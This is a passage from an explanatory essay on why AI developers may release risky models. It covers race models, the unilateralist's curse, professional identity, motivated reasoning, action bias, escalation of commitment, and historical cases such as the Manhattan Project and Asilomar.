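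*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

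Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

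With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry that its own AI will fail. Reducing enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Enmity can have motives other than greed, as the distrust among the founders of rival AI companies shows. A founder who thinks a rival's success would be a disaster for humanity has the same high e as one who cares only about winning, so in the model both skimp equally on safety.

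In the University of Chicago model, a race with more firms is also riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put a larger proportion into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out still suffers any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning applies to the table's grave game, where a firm whose rival releases loses 1 if it also releases and 3 if it holds back.

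Polborn's earlier paper reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms, at least when the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. In that case, the risk is highest with two developers. Having five instead lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6.7% to 4.5% in the milder example and from 42% to 32% in the more decisive one. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each victim however many others it kills. Polborn worked on both papers, so the conflict comes from their assumptions. The Chicago model describes how firms divide research budgets, whereas the earlier model is closer to a release decision, in which the least careful developer can expose everyone to harm. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether another competitor would make releases more dangerous. There is closer agreement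 between the models that having any rival is worse than having none.

### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% when each also knows the other's. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader who discovers that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

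This result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect the outcome and vary how decisive a lead is. Firms that learn they are close then compete harder, while firms that learn they are far apart relax. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is highly decisive, and it is usually safer in less decisive races.

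Information can also help firms to trust each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay between building and deployment, the harder it is to sustain restraint. AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company that watches only its competitors' launches learns too late whether they have slowed down.

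### When profit alone favours restraint

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit and that a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. Even so, the firms do not always race. When the danger is low, mutual racing is stable and mutual restraint is not. When the danger is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so mutual racing is not stable. At levels in between, either can be stable, as in an assurance game.

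Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress increases its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 1. The middle range then runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to a rate of 1. In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing down temporarily would give the firm a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The firm races to avoid a loss of about 1.5%, although both firms would do better if both slowed down. Faster safety research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain, but neither ensures that firms will choose it when both racing and restraint are possible.

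A company's willingness to slow down alongside its competitors is therefore weak evidence that it puts the public ahead of profit, and so is its support for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies.

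*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule might make. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for 44%.

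These figures cannot show that competition causes the present pace, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that labs would choose the assumed speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway, so the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would from a rule binding everyone. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but each lab still has as much to gain from going faster.

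### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people respond to competition in this way. They paired online volunteers as heads of competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player whose company had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

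A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose safe in a nine-round game would each get 59 units, while two who always chose unsafe would expect about 7. But a player who chose unsafe just once against an always-safe opponent would win outright and expect about 99. Players therefore had a strong reason to take slightly more risk than their opponent, but also to keep the risk-taking from escalating.

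The researchers analysed 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, the researchers found no difference. Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. The higher figure in the 10% group is hard to interpret because the researchers recruited that group later and from a different mix of countries. Once they controlled for such differences, the effect was not statistically significant.

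An opponent's behaviour mattered more. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks after a round in which both had chosen safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned either test in advance, and they warn that these associations do not establish cause.

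The experiment suggests that people may copy a rival's risky behaviour while paying little attention to the size of the risk. If so, greater danger may not produce the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh hope for. But the experiment is limited evidence about AI companies, because players were competing for a few pounds and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger other people.

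### One mistaken optimist among five

A risky release can also happen without any rivalry or selfishness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. The unilateralist's curse is that if each follows their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group, because one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen.

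Suppose five developers have similar models that are not safe to release, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one releases. One developer's mistake is enough to expose the public, so the risk grows with the number of developers, reaching 89% with ten.

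Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because it valued the item more highly than everyone else did. A developer can correct for this if it knows what the others concluded. Suppose a release is as likely to be safe as not, and each developer judges correctly 80% of the time. If four developers judge it unsafe and one judges it safe, the chance that it is safe is only about 1.5%. The lone optimist should therefore defer to the others even if it trusts its own tests. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage acting alone in such cases.

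In practice, a developer rarely knows what its competitors have concluded. A company that has not released a similar model may have judged it too dangerous or may not have built one. Developers' mistakes are also not independent, since they read the same research and use some of the same outside testers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be 20%, compared with 67% if their mistakes were independent. The true figure is probably between the two.

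Requiring unanimous agreement would create the opposite problem by blocking safe releases. If each of five developers independently had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe release, at least one would block it 67% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends people who act without wide agreement and notes that others often invoke the curse to stop someone from acting. A majority vote among the five developers would be wrong only about 6% of the time, whether the release was safe or unsafe. But they would have to share their evidence and abide by the result, which commercial competitors have little reason to do.

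### Profit and concern for the world

The race models don't specify what prize companies are competing for. For a firm making a private calculation, the prize is money. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told prospective shareholders that its potential market was worth $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that came from business applications, although the world market for software and information technology is only $5–6 trillion. The essay argues that the windfall for reaching AGI first is an illusion. If so, companies may be racing because they have misjudged the prize, and a model of rational competition would explain their behaviour only by taking that mistake as given.

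People who care only about a developer's profit and people who sincerely care about the world can both favor the same risky release. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring the world $5 billion of benefits, including that profit. It has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would do $300 billion of damage and destroy the developer, which is worth $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so it expects to gain $1 billion overall. The expected damage to the world is $6 billion, which is more than the benefit. But suppose there is an even chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Under the marginal-risk argument, only half of the expected damage, or $3 billion, then counts against the release, which appears to do the world $2 billion of good.

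If the rival drops out, profit and concern for the world should lead to different decisions. The release's expected harm to the world is then $1 billion, but the developer still expects to make $1 billion. The firm can lose no more than its own value, however much damage it does to others, so profit justifies risks that concern for the world does not. This difference is hard to see when there is a competitor, and most large developers have had close competitors for as long as they have been releasing dangerous models.

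### Safety spending and other gaps in the models

Simple race models predict much less caution than companies show. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are close together should spend almost nothing on safety when a small lead decides the race. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in a summary of their work on information that leading AI labs publish their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety research. They think the explanation is uncertainty, because cutting corners isn't worth the added risk of an accident if it only slightly improves a company's chance of winning.

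Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. The same model can predict a perfectly safe race or a very dangerous one, depending on how decisive an economist assumes a lead to be, and nobody has measured this for AI. Gan assumes that labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety and does not try to explain why. Safety work may also be profitable, since businesses want reliable products and an accident could drive customers away. Or the people who run the labs may care about safety for its own sake, which most of these models leave out.

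The models also do not easily explain why companies behave so differently. In Polborn's model, all developers settle on the same restrictions, even when some want to win much more than others. But in 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest hacking model to selected defenders, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The two companies have different business models and operate under different governments, which may account for much of the contrast.

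Competition also cannot explain a company's beliefs about the danger. Race models take the expected damage as given, but real developers have to estimate it, and their estimate can change the decision. In the table, a firm that would always release when the expected damage is 2 would hold back at 4 if it trusted its rival to do the same.

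## How could professional identity and the wish to act shape a release decision?

In the hypothetical launch meeting, the heads of research and safeguards sincerely disagreed about the chance of failure. Social scientists have proposed several ways a person's job could produce such a disagreement, or determine the release decision before anyone estimates the risk.

### Asking what the role requires

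March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two ways of deciding. In a logic of consequences, people predict the results of each option and choose the one that best serves their goals. In a logic of appropriateness, they consider who they are and what situation they face, then do what such a person does in that situation. A nurse who treats an injured burglar, for example, probably hasn't weighed the consequences first. Olsen and March write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow rules of appropriate behavior because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate".

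At an AI company, the logic of appropriateness would matter most when someone decides which questions to discuss. Engineers who see releasing models as their job will ask when a model can be released and which safeguards it needs, but may never ask whether to release it. March and Olsen describe a similar general pattern, in which rules settle the main question and people weigh consequences only for what remains open. They also describe the reverse, in which people weigh the consequences of big decisions and follow their roles on the details. In its account of Fable 5, Anthropic discusses at length the tradeoffs in how broad the classifiers should be. This is consistent with everyone having taken a launch for granted, but also with leaders having weighed whether to launch at an earlier meeting.

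March and Olsen suggest that people tend to follow whichever logic gives the clearer answer. If so, roles should matter a great deal in AI, because a developer is usually much surer of what a leading AI company does than of its own estimate of catastrophic risk. They also suggest that people rely more on rules as they gain experience of a situation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and by November it had put three Fable models on general sale. Habit could explain the change, but so could evidence, since each launch without a disaster is some reason to expect the next one to go well.

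The two logics are hard to separate because a determined theorist can restate either in terms of the other. A rule of shipping quickly may rest on an earlier calculation that speed is beneficial. A company may also publish a careful cost-benefit analysis because that is what a responsible AI company does, in which case it will publish one with every launch, but the analysis will never stop a launch. March and Olsen, who were writing about states and treaties, concede that the historical evidence partly supports each view and does not clearly favour either.

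### The price of acting out of character

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, keep the economist's calculation but add self-image to it. They write person j's utility, or overall satisfaction, as

U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j)

where a_j stands for the person's own actions, a_−j for everyone else's, and I_j for the person's identity. Identity depends on the social categories a person belongs to, how well the person matches the ideal for those categories, and whether people behave as the categories prescribe. Breaking a prescription hurts even if nobody punishes it. Among their examples are graduates who donate to their own university rather than to whichever charity would do the most good, and mountaineers who accept misery and danger because climbing strengthens their sense of self.

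Professional identity would affect a release decision when people choose what to do, after they have made their estimates. Suppose a product director believes that waiting a month for more tests is better than launching now by 3 units, counting everything she cares about except her self-image. If delay feels like failing at her job, and that feeling counts for 5 units against waiting, she launches. If the tests had found something worse and waiting were better by 8 units, she would wait. For a security director with the same evidence, approving a launch before the tests are finished might count for 5 units against launching, so he waits unless launching is better by more than 5. The two disagree only when the options are less than 5 units apart. On this account, identity can change a close decision, but it would have to matter enormously to explain a launch despite overwhelming evidence against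 it.

Other people's actions can also threaten an identity. Akerlof and Kranton discuss men who harassed women for taking jobs such as coal handling, and suggest that the women's presence made the men feel less masculine. By analogy, a rival's launch could hurt researchers who see themselves as the leaders of their field, even if no customer left. They might then rush out a release that brings in no extra money, which a model of companies competing for profit would not predict. Managers can partly counter this by giving status to employees who find serious flaws, which makes approving a bad launch more uncomfortable.

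The model's weakness is that an economist can explain almost any choice by adding a suitable feeling afterwards. The experiments behind it do show that categories affect behaviour. When researchers randomly gave people labels as trivial as "odd" and "even", people gave larger rewards to those who shared their label, although the choices were anonymous and brought them nothing. But participants gave up little by handing out small rewards in a laboratory, and the experiments don't show how much an executive would sacrifice to keep feeling like a builder.

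### Reasoning towards a wanted answer

Motivated reasoning would enter earlier, in the estimates of costs and benefits. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes between wanting an accurate conclusion and wanting a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Students who want to believe they will do well, for instance, may remember more of their past successes than their failures, yet they feel objective because each memory is true.

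Kunda also stresses that people cannot believe whatever they like. They need a justification that might persuade a neutral observer, and they often accept a conclusion they dislike when the evidence for it is strong. A wish can therefore shift an estimate further when the evidence supports a wider range of estimates. In the hypothetical meeting, the launch broke even at a 5% chance of failure, and people could defend any estimate from 3% to 8%. Someone who wanted to launch only had to favor an estimate below 5%. If the tests had supported no estimate below 20%, selective memory would not have been enough to justify the launch.

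In the 1970s, critics objected that people in every experiment on motivated reasoning might have reached flattering conclusions because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. The same doubt applies to the head of research, who has shipped six models without a catastrophe. Six safe launches would happen 83% of the time if the chance of failure were 3% per launch, and 61% of the time if it were 8%. Her record therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.4 to 1. If she treats it as strong proof, her wish to launch may be biasing her, or she may be making an ordinary statistical mistake. One way to tell is to ask how much a rival's six safe launches would reassure her.

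In some of the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Before testing begins, a company could therefore name the people who will question the launch team. This might not work, because in other experiments a desire for accuracy left people's biases intact or even made their judgements worse.

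### Goalkeepers and the preference for doing something

The best-known evidence for action bias comes from football. For *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues collected film of 311 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must choose whether to dive or stay put at about the same time as the kicker chooses where to aim. Three judges recorded where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. The researchers excluded shots that missed the goal and a few kicks on which the judges disagreed, which left 286.

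| Goalkeeper's choice | Share of kicks | Kicks saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dived left | 49.3% | 20 of 141 (14.2%) |
| Dived right | 44.4% | 16 of 127 (12.6%) |
| Stayed in the centre | 6.3% | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |

Goalkeepers saved penalties far more often when they stayed in the centre, yet they almost always dived. Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which holds that people feel worse about a bad result if it follows unusual behaviour. A goalkeeper who dives the wrong way seems unlucky, but one who stands still appears not to have tried. In a survey of 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, 25 said diving was more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence about their feelings is weaker. When asked how bad it would feel to concede a goal after each choice, 17 gave every choice the same rating, and 11 of the other 15 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre.

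The result is fragile, since only 18 goalkeepers stayed put. If one of the six shots they saved had gone in, the difference between staying and diving would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Those 18 also faced a central kick 56% of the time, compared with 29% for all goalkeepers, either by luck or because they had read the kicker's intentions. If they had faced central kicks at the ordinary rate and still saved 60% of them, the advantage of staying would have been much smaller. Staying would have stopped about 17% of penalties, compared with about 12% for diving left on the same assumption.

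A more basic criticism is that kickers respond to goalkeepers. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that if goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would aim for the sides. *Should I stay or should I go* (2009), a study from a Munich sociology institute, argues that this undermines their conclusion. It treats each penalty as a game between two players and adds 1,043 German Bundesliga penalties to the earlier data. It finds that goalkeepers behave very close to optimally, so their belief in diving is a good rule of thumb rather than a bias.

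Action bias is also less common than its opposite. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found that people judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from a failure to act. The average effect was moderate, at a little under half a standard deviation, but publication bias may have inflated it. It was also weaker for decisions than for moral judgements. Most people would therefore probably blame a company more for a harmful release than for a harmful delay. Norm theory predicts more blame for the delay only where releasing is what people normally do.

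Action bias would enter a release decision when somebody proposes waiting for more information. At a company that launches a model every two months, executives may dread being the ones who waited and were overtaken. If they launch and something goes wrong, they can tell themselves they did what any developer would have done. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that recent failure strengthens the bias, since central bankers in a weak economy, for example, want to be able to say they tried something. Executives whose company has just lost customers to a rival may feel the same. But researchers could compare hundreds of similar penalty kicks with known results, while each model launch is different and nobody sees what would have happened after a delay.

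### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The American project to build an atomic bomb offers a better historical test of professional identity, because its main stated reason disappeared before the work was finished. Many of the scientists, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat recalled that he had "convinced" himself that the only defence against a German bomb was the threat of retaliation with an Allied one. In hindsight, Rotblat called this deterrence argument a folly and a rationalisation.

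When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project, he resigned from the Manhattan Project. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he admitted that he had doubted for some time whether his presence was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

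The other scientists were less content than Rotblat's lone departure suggests. Secrecy kept many of the staff from knowing what he knew. US authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, so his example could hardly persuade others. The scientists' response to Germany's surrender in May 1945 is clearer evidence, since everybody knew about the surrender. They carried on, and tested the first bomb ten weeks later.

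Those who stayed gave different reasons. In his 1985 article, Rotblat reported that the reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, said in a 1981 television interview that he had not reconsidered after Germany's defeat: "I simply didn't think." Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had a job to do and began thinking about its moral implications only around the time the bomb fell on Japan.

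Feynman's and Bethe's recollections fit the logic of appropriateness better than motivated reasoning. Both men described people doing their jobs without asking whether the original argument, the threat of a German bomb, still held. Neither described finding a new argument to replace it. People may also have continued partly because of what they had already put into the project, a tendency called escalation of commitment. But both men were looking back, and Feynman thought his failure to reconsider had been immoral, so regret may have affected his memory.

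Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, is sceptical of later defences of the Manhattan Project, such as the lives saved by ending the war or the claim that the bomb was inevitable. Nielsen, who has worked both on AI and at the Los Alamos laboratory, thinks these reasons played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. Speaking to an audience that included many AI workers, he compared their position to that of the bomb's builders. He said that people who fear AI but work on it anyway justify themselves in ways that "all-too-often seem self-serving or self-deceiving". One senior employee of an AI start-up put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50% and told him that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". That reason concerns personal benefit rather than identity, and it involves little self-deception.

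The scientists who stayed may reasonably have continued for a reason that would not have justified starting. The war with Japan was still going on, and the fighting on Okinawa in the spring of 1945 killed more than 12,000 Americans and far more Japanese. Suppose the whole project cost 10 units, preventing a German monopoly was worth 12, and ending the Pacific war sooner was worth 4. Ending the Pacific war sooner would not by itself have justified the project in 1942, but by May 1945, with perhaps 2 units left to spend, it would have justified finishing. A change of reasons is therefore not proof of motivated reasoning.

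This defence applies only to the money and labour already spent. The deaths in the bombed cities and a later arms race still lay ahead, and the scientists could have weighed them afresh, as some did. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan. Its members had stayed on the project despite opposing such an attack, so staying didn't show that a scientist agreed with how the government might use the bomb.

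### "Technically sweet"

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave the best-known description of a builder's motives. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) records him telling a government board in April 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He was talking about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark to explain the much less powerful atomic bomb.

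In October 1949, a committee of government advisers chaired by Oppenheimer recommended against developing that weapon. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him acknowledging that he had signed an annex to the committee's report saying such a bomb "should never be produced", though he denied that the opposition was unqualified and permanent. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. Oppenheimer's resistance faded after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design in 1951 that looked likely to work. He made the remark while explaining that change, and added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

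If the hydrogen bomb was too terrible to build in 1949, a better design did not make it less terrible. This is the best reason to think the advisers changed their minds because they enjoyed a good solution and were in the habit of pursuing one. But the 1949 objections were partly practical, since the earlier design might never have worked. A workable design also made it more likely that the Soviet Union would find one, and an adviser weighing consequences could have changed position for that reason.

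Oppenheimer also had reason to play up his enthusiasm, because the board was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. An essay also called *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) explains that one of the charges was that he had held the programme back by failing to support it eagerly enough after Truman's order. Telling the board that nobody could resist a good design helped to answer that charge. The remark is therefore better evidence that a leading scientist found the motive believable than that it moved him.

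### Biologists who agreed to wait

Professional identity can also favour restraint. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When colleagues warned him of the danger, he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the technique's main inventors.

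Researchers appear to have respected the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but that some experiments were still too dangerous to attempt. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976.

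The biologists of 1974 were as keen on elegant experiments as the physicists at Los Alamos had been, but they also believed that a good scientist warns others about a hazard and waits for their judgement. A scientist who stopped work at Los Alamos during the war risked looking like a deserter, whereas a biologist who carried on in 1974 would have looked irresponsible. So if professional identity matters, whether it pushes scientists to carry on or to stop depends on what their profession admires.

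The biologists had other reasons for restraint. They feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them about liability for accidents. The general pause lasted only about seven months, and because everyone observed it, nobody lost a discovery to a rival by pausing. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the researchers had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and that commercial interests would make a similar agreement harder. Asilomar shows that a profession can restrain itself, but the biologists faced easier conditions than today's AI developers, who have shareholders and launch dates.

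### A self-image that fits any decision

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply the idea of motivated reasoning to AI developers. They list profit, national security and a human tendency "to wear blinders so as to see oneself as being and doing good" among the pressures towards building dangerous AI agents. They write that developers' interests might be financial but could also come from a positive self-image or a desire for power. They cite Kunda for the psychology but offer no direct evidence about developers' thinking, and say only that such factors may be at work. They are also discussing the race to build superintelligent agents, which differs from a decision to launch a particular product.

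Critics on online AI safety forums argue that when safety seriously conflicts with a company's ability to advance, safety always loses, and employees then change how they see themselves so that the decision seems responsible. These critics accept that many employees mean well and that companies do useful safety research, but they expect that research to continue only while it requires little sacrifice. A researcher at one of the companies replied that employees can disagree with their employer without inventing excuses for it, but conceded that proposals to delay a release meet far more resistance than requests for computing power.

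If a company's self-image can adjust to justify whatever the company does, no decision could count against the theory that self-image shapes releases. A launch would confirm the theory, and critics could dismiss a delay as a small sacrifice or good publicity. This version of the theory also claims more than the psychology it relies on supports, because Kunda found that people give up conclusions they cannot plausibly defend.

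A narrower version of the claim is testable if its supporters say in advance what would count as a large sacrifice. They might predict, for example, that no company will hold back a finished model for more than two months on safety grounds while a rival is about to launch. One of the forum critics has named such an outcome: a company gives up a valuable government partnership rather than its principles and remains a leading developer. Without such a threshold, people will interpret the same event in opposite ways. For example, OpenAI's delay of several weeks to parts of Astra's development and release could be a real sacrifice or a minor concession for a smoother launch.

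Even if safety concerns never stopped a launch, that would not show that self-image was responsible, because a company that cared only about money would behave the same way. The self-image theory differs in predicting that executives decide to launch first and find reasons later. To check this, executives could write down their reasons for launching, and the results that would change their minds, before the tests begin. If those results arrived and they launched anyway for a reason they had never mentioned, that would support the theory, especially if they would have rejected the same reason from a competitor. If they cancelled the launch and accepted the loss, that would count against it.

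The critics also don't distinguish between two ways that approval of a release can rise among staff. Objectors may leave, or they may stay and persuade themselves that the release is right. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees approve of a release and 20 object. If 15 of the objectors resign, approval among the remaining 85 rises to 94%, although nobody has changed their mind. Interviews with current staff would find nearly the same level of approval if those 15 had stayed and persuaded themselves. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to follow the same people, including those who leave, through several launches.

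## How does a planned release become hard to stop?

A risky launch can go ahead even if nobody involved is biased or vain. Over several months, a company pays for the work, sets a date, tells customers and investors about it, and tests the model in whatever time is left. These are ordinary management steps, but each makes a delay more expensive. Suppose testers find a flaw serious enough to justify a delay that costs up to 20 units. Twelve weeks before launch, a month's delay costs 5 units, so the company waits. One week before launch, the same delay costs 40 units, so the company launches on schedule. The real mistake was looking for the flaw so late, since it is equally dangerous in both cases.

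### Money already spent and money still owed

Developers commit money long before they know how a model will turn out. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, wrote that if ChatGPT fell out of favour, OpenAI might not earn enough to pay for $1.4 trillion worth of deals. Future bills like these are a real reason to keep selling. People often treat money already spent as a reason too, even though a company cannot recover it by launching a bad product. This is called escalation of commitment, and it may have kept some scientists on the Manhattan Project.

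The management researcher Barry Staw ran the classic experiment, which he circulated as a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in 1974 and published in a journal in 1976. He asked 240 business students to act as the financial vice-president of a fictional company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had declined over the next five years, and others that it had improved. All the students then divided another $20 million between the divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division that had received the first grant.

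| Who made the first choice | The division declined | The division improved |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students gave by far the most money to a failing division that they had picked themselves. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their earlier choice. However, everyone who picked a division presumably liked it, whereas some of the students whose predecessor had picked it would have preferred the other one. If students who liked the failing division gave it $13 million and those who preferred its rival gave it $6 million, an evenly split group would give an average of $9.5 million, almost exactly what Staw found. So the students may have been sticking to their original opinion rather than trying to defend a decision. In that case, handing a launch decision to a new manager would help only if the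 new manager was less keen on the product.

Later research gives the effect qualified support. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled decades of studies and found that people responsible for the first decision escalate more on average. Attempts to repeat Staw's own experiment have gone less well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failure in 2021 and a mixed result in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. All these studies concern projects that are failing to meet their own goals. A dangerous AI model may be a commercial success, so its developer may want to continue even without a need to justify past spending.

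### A fixed date and shrinking tests

Once a company sets a release date, it usually has less time than it thinks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The students predicted an average of 34 days and took about 56. When a launch date is fixed, an overrun reduces the time for whatever comes last, which is often testing the finished model. If a 12-week plan allows eight weeks for building and four for testing, and building takes ten weeks, only two weeks remain for testing.

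Telling other people the release date makes it harder to change. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing wrong answers from others. Those who had first written down and signed their answers went along with the group much less often. Commitment protected them from error, but an executive who has promised investors a spring launch may resist a bad test result just as firmly.

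### Challenger and the burden of proof

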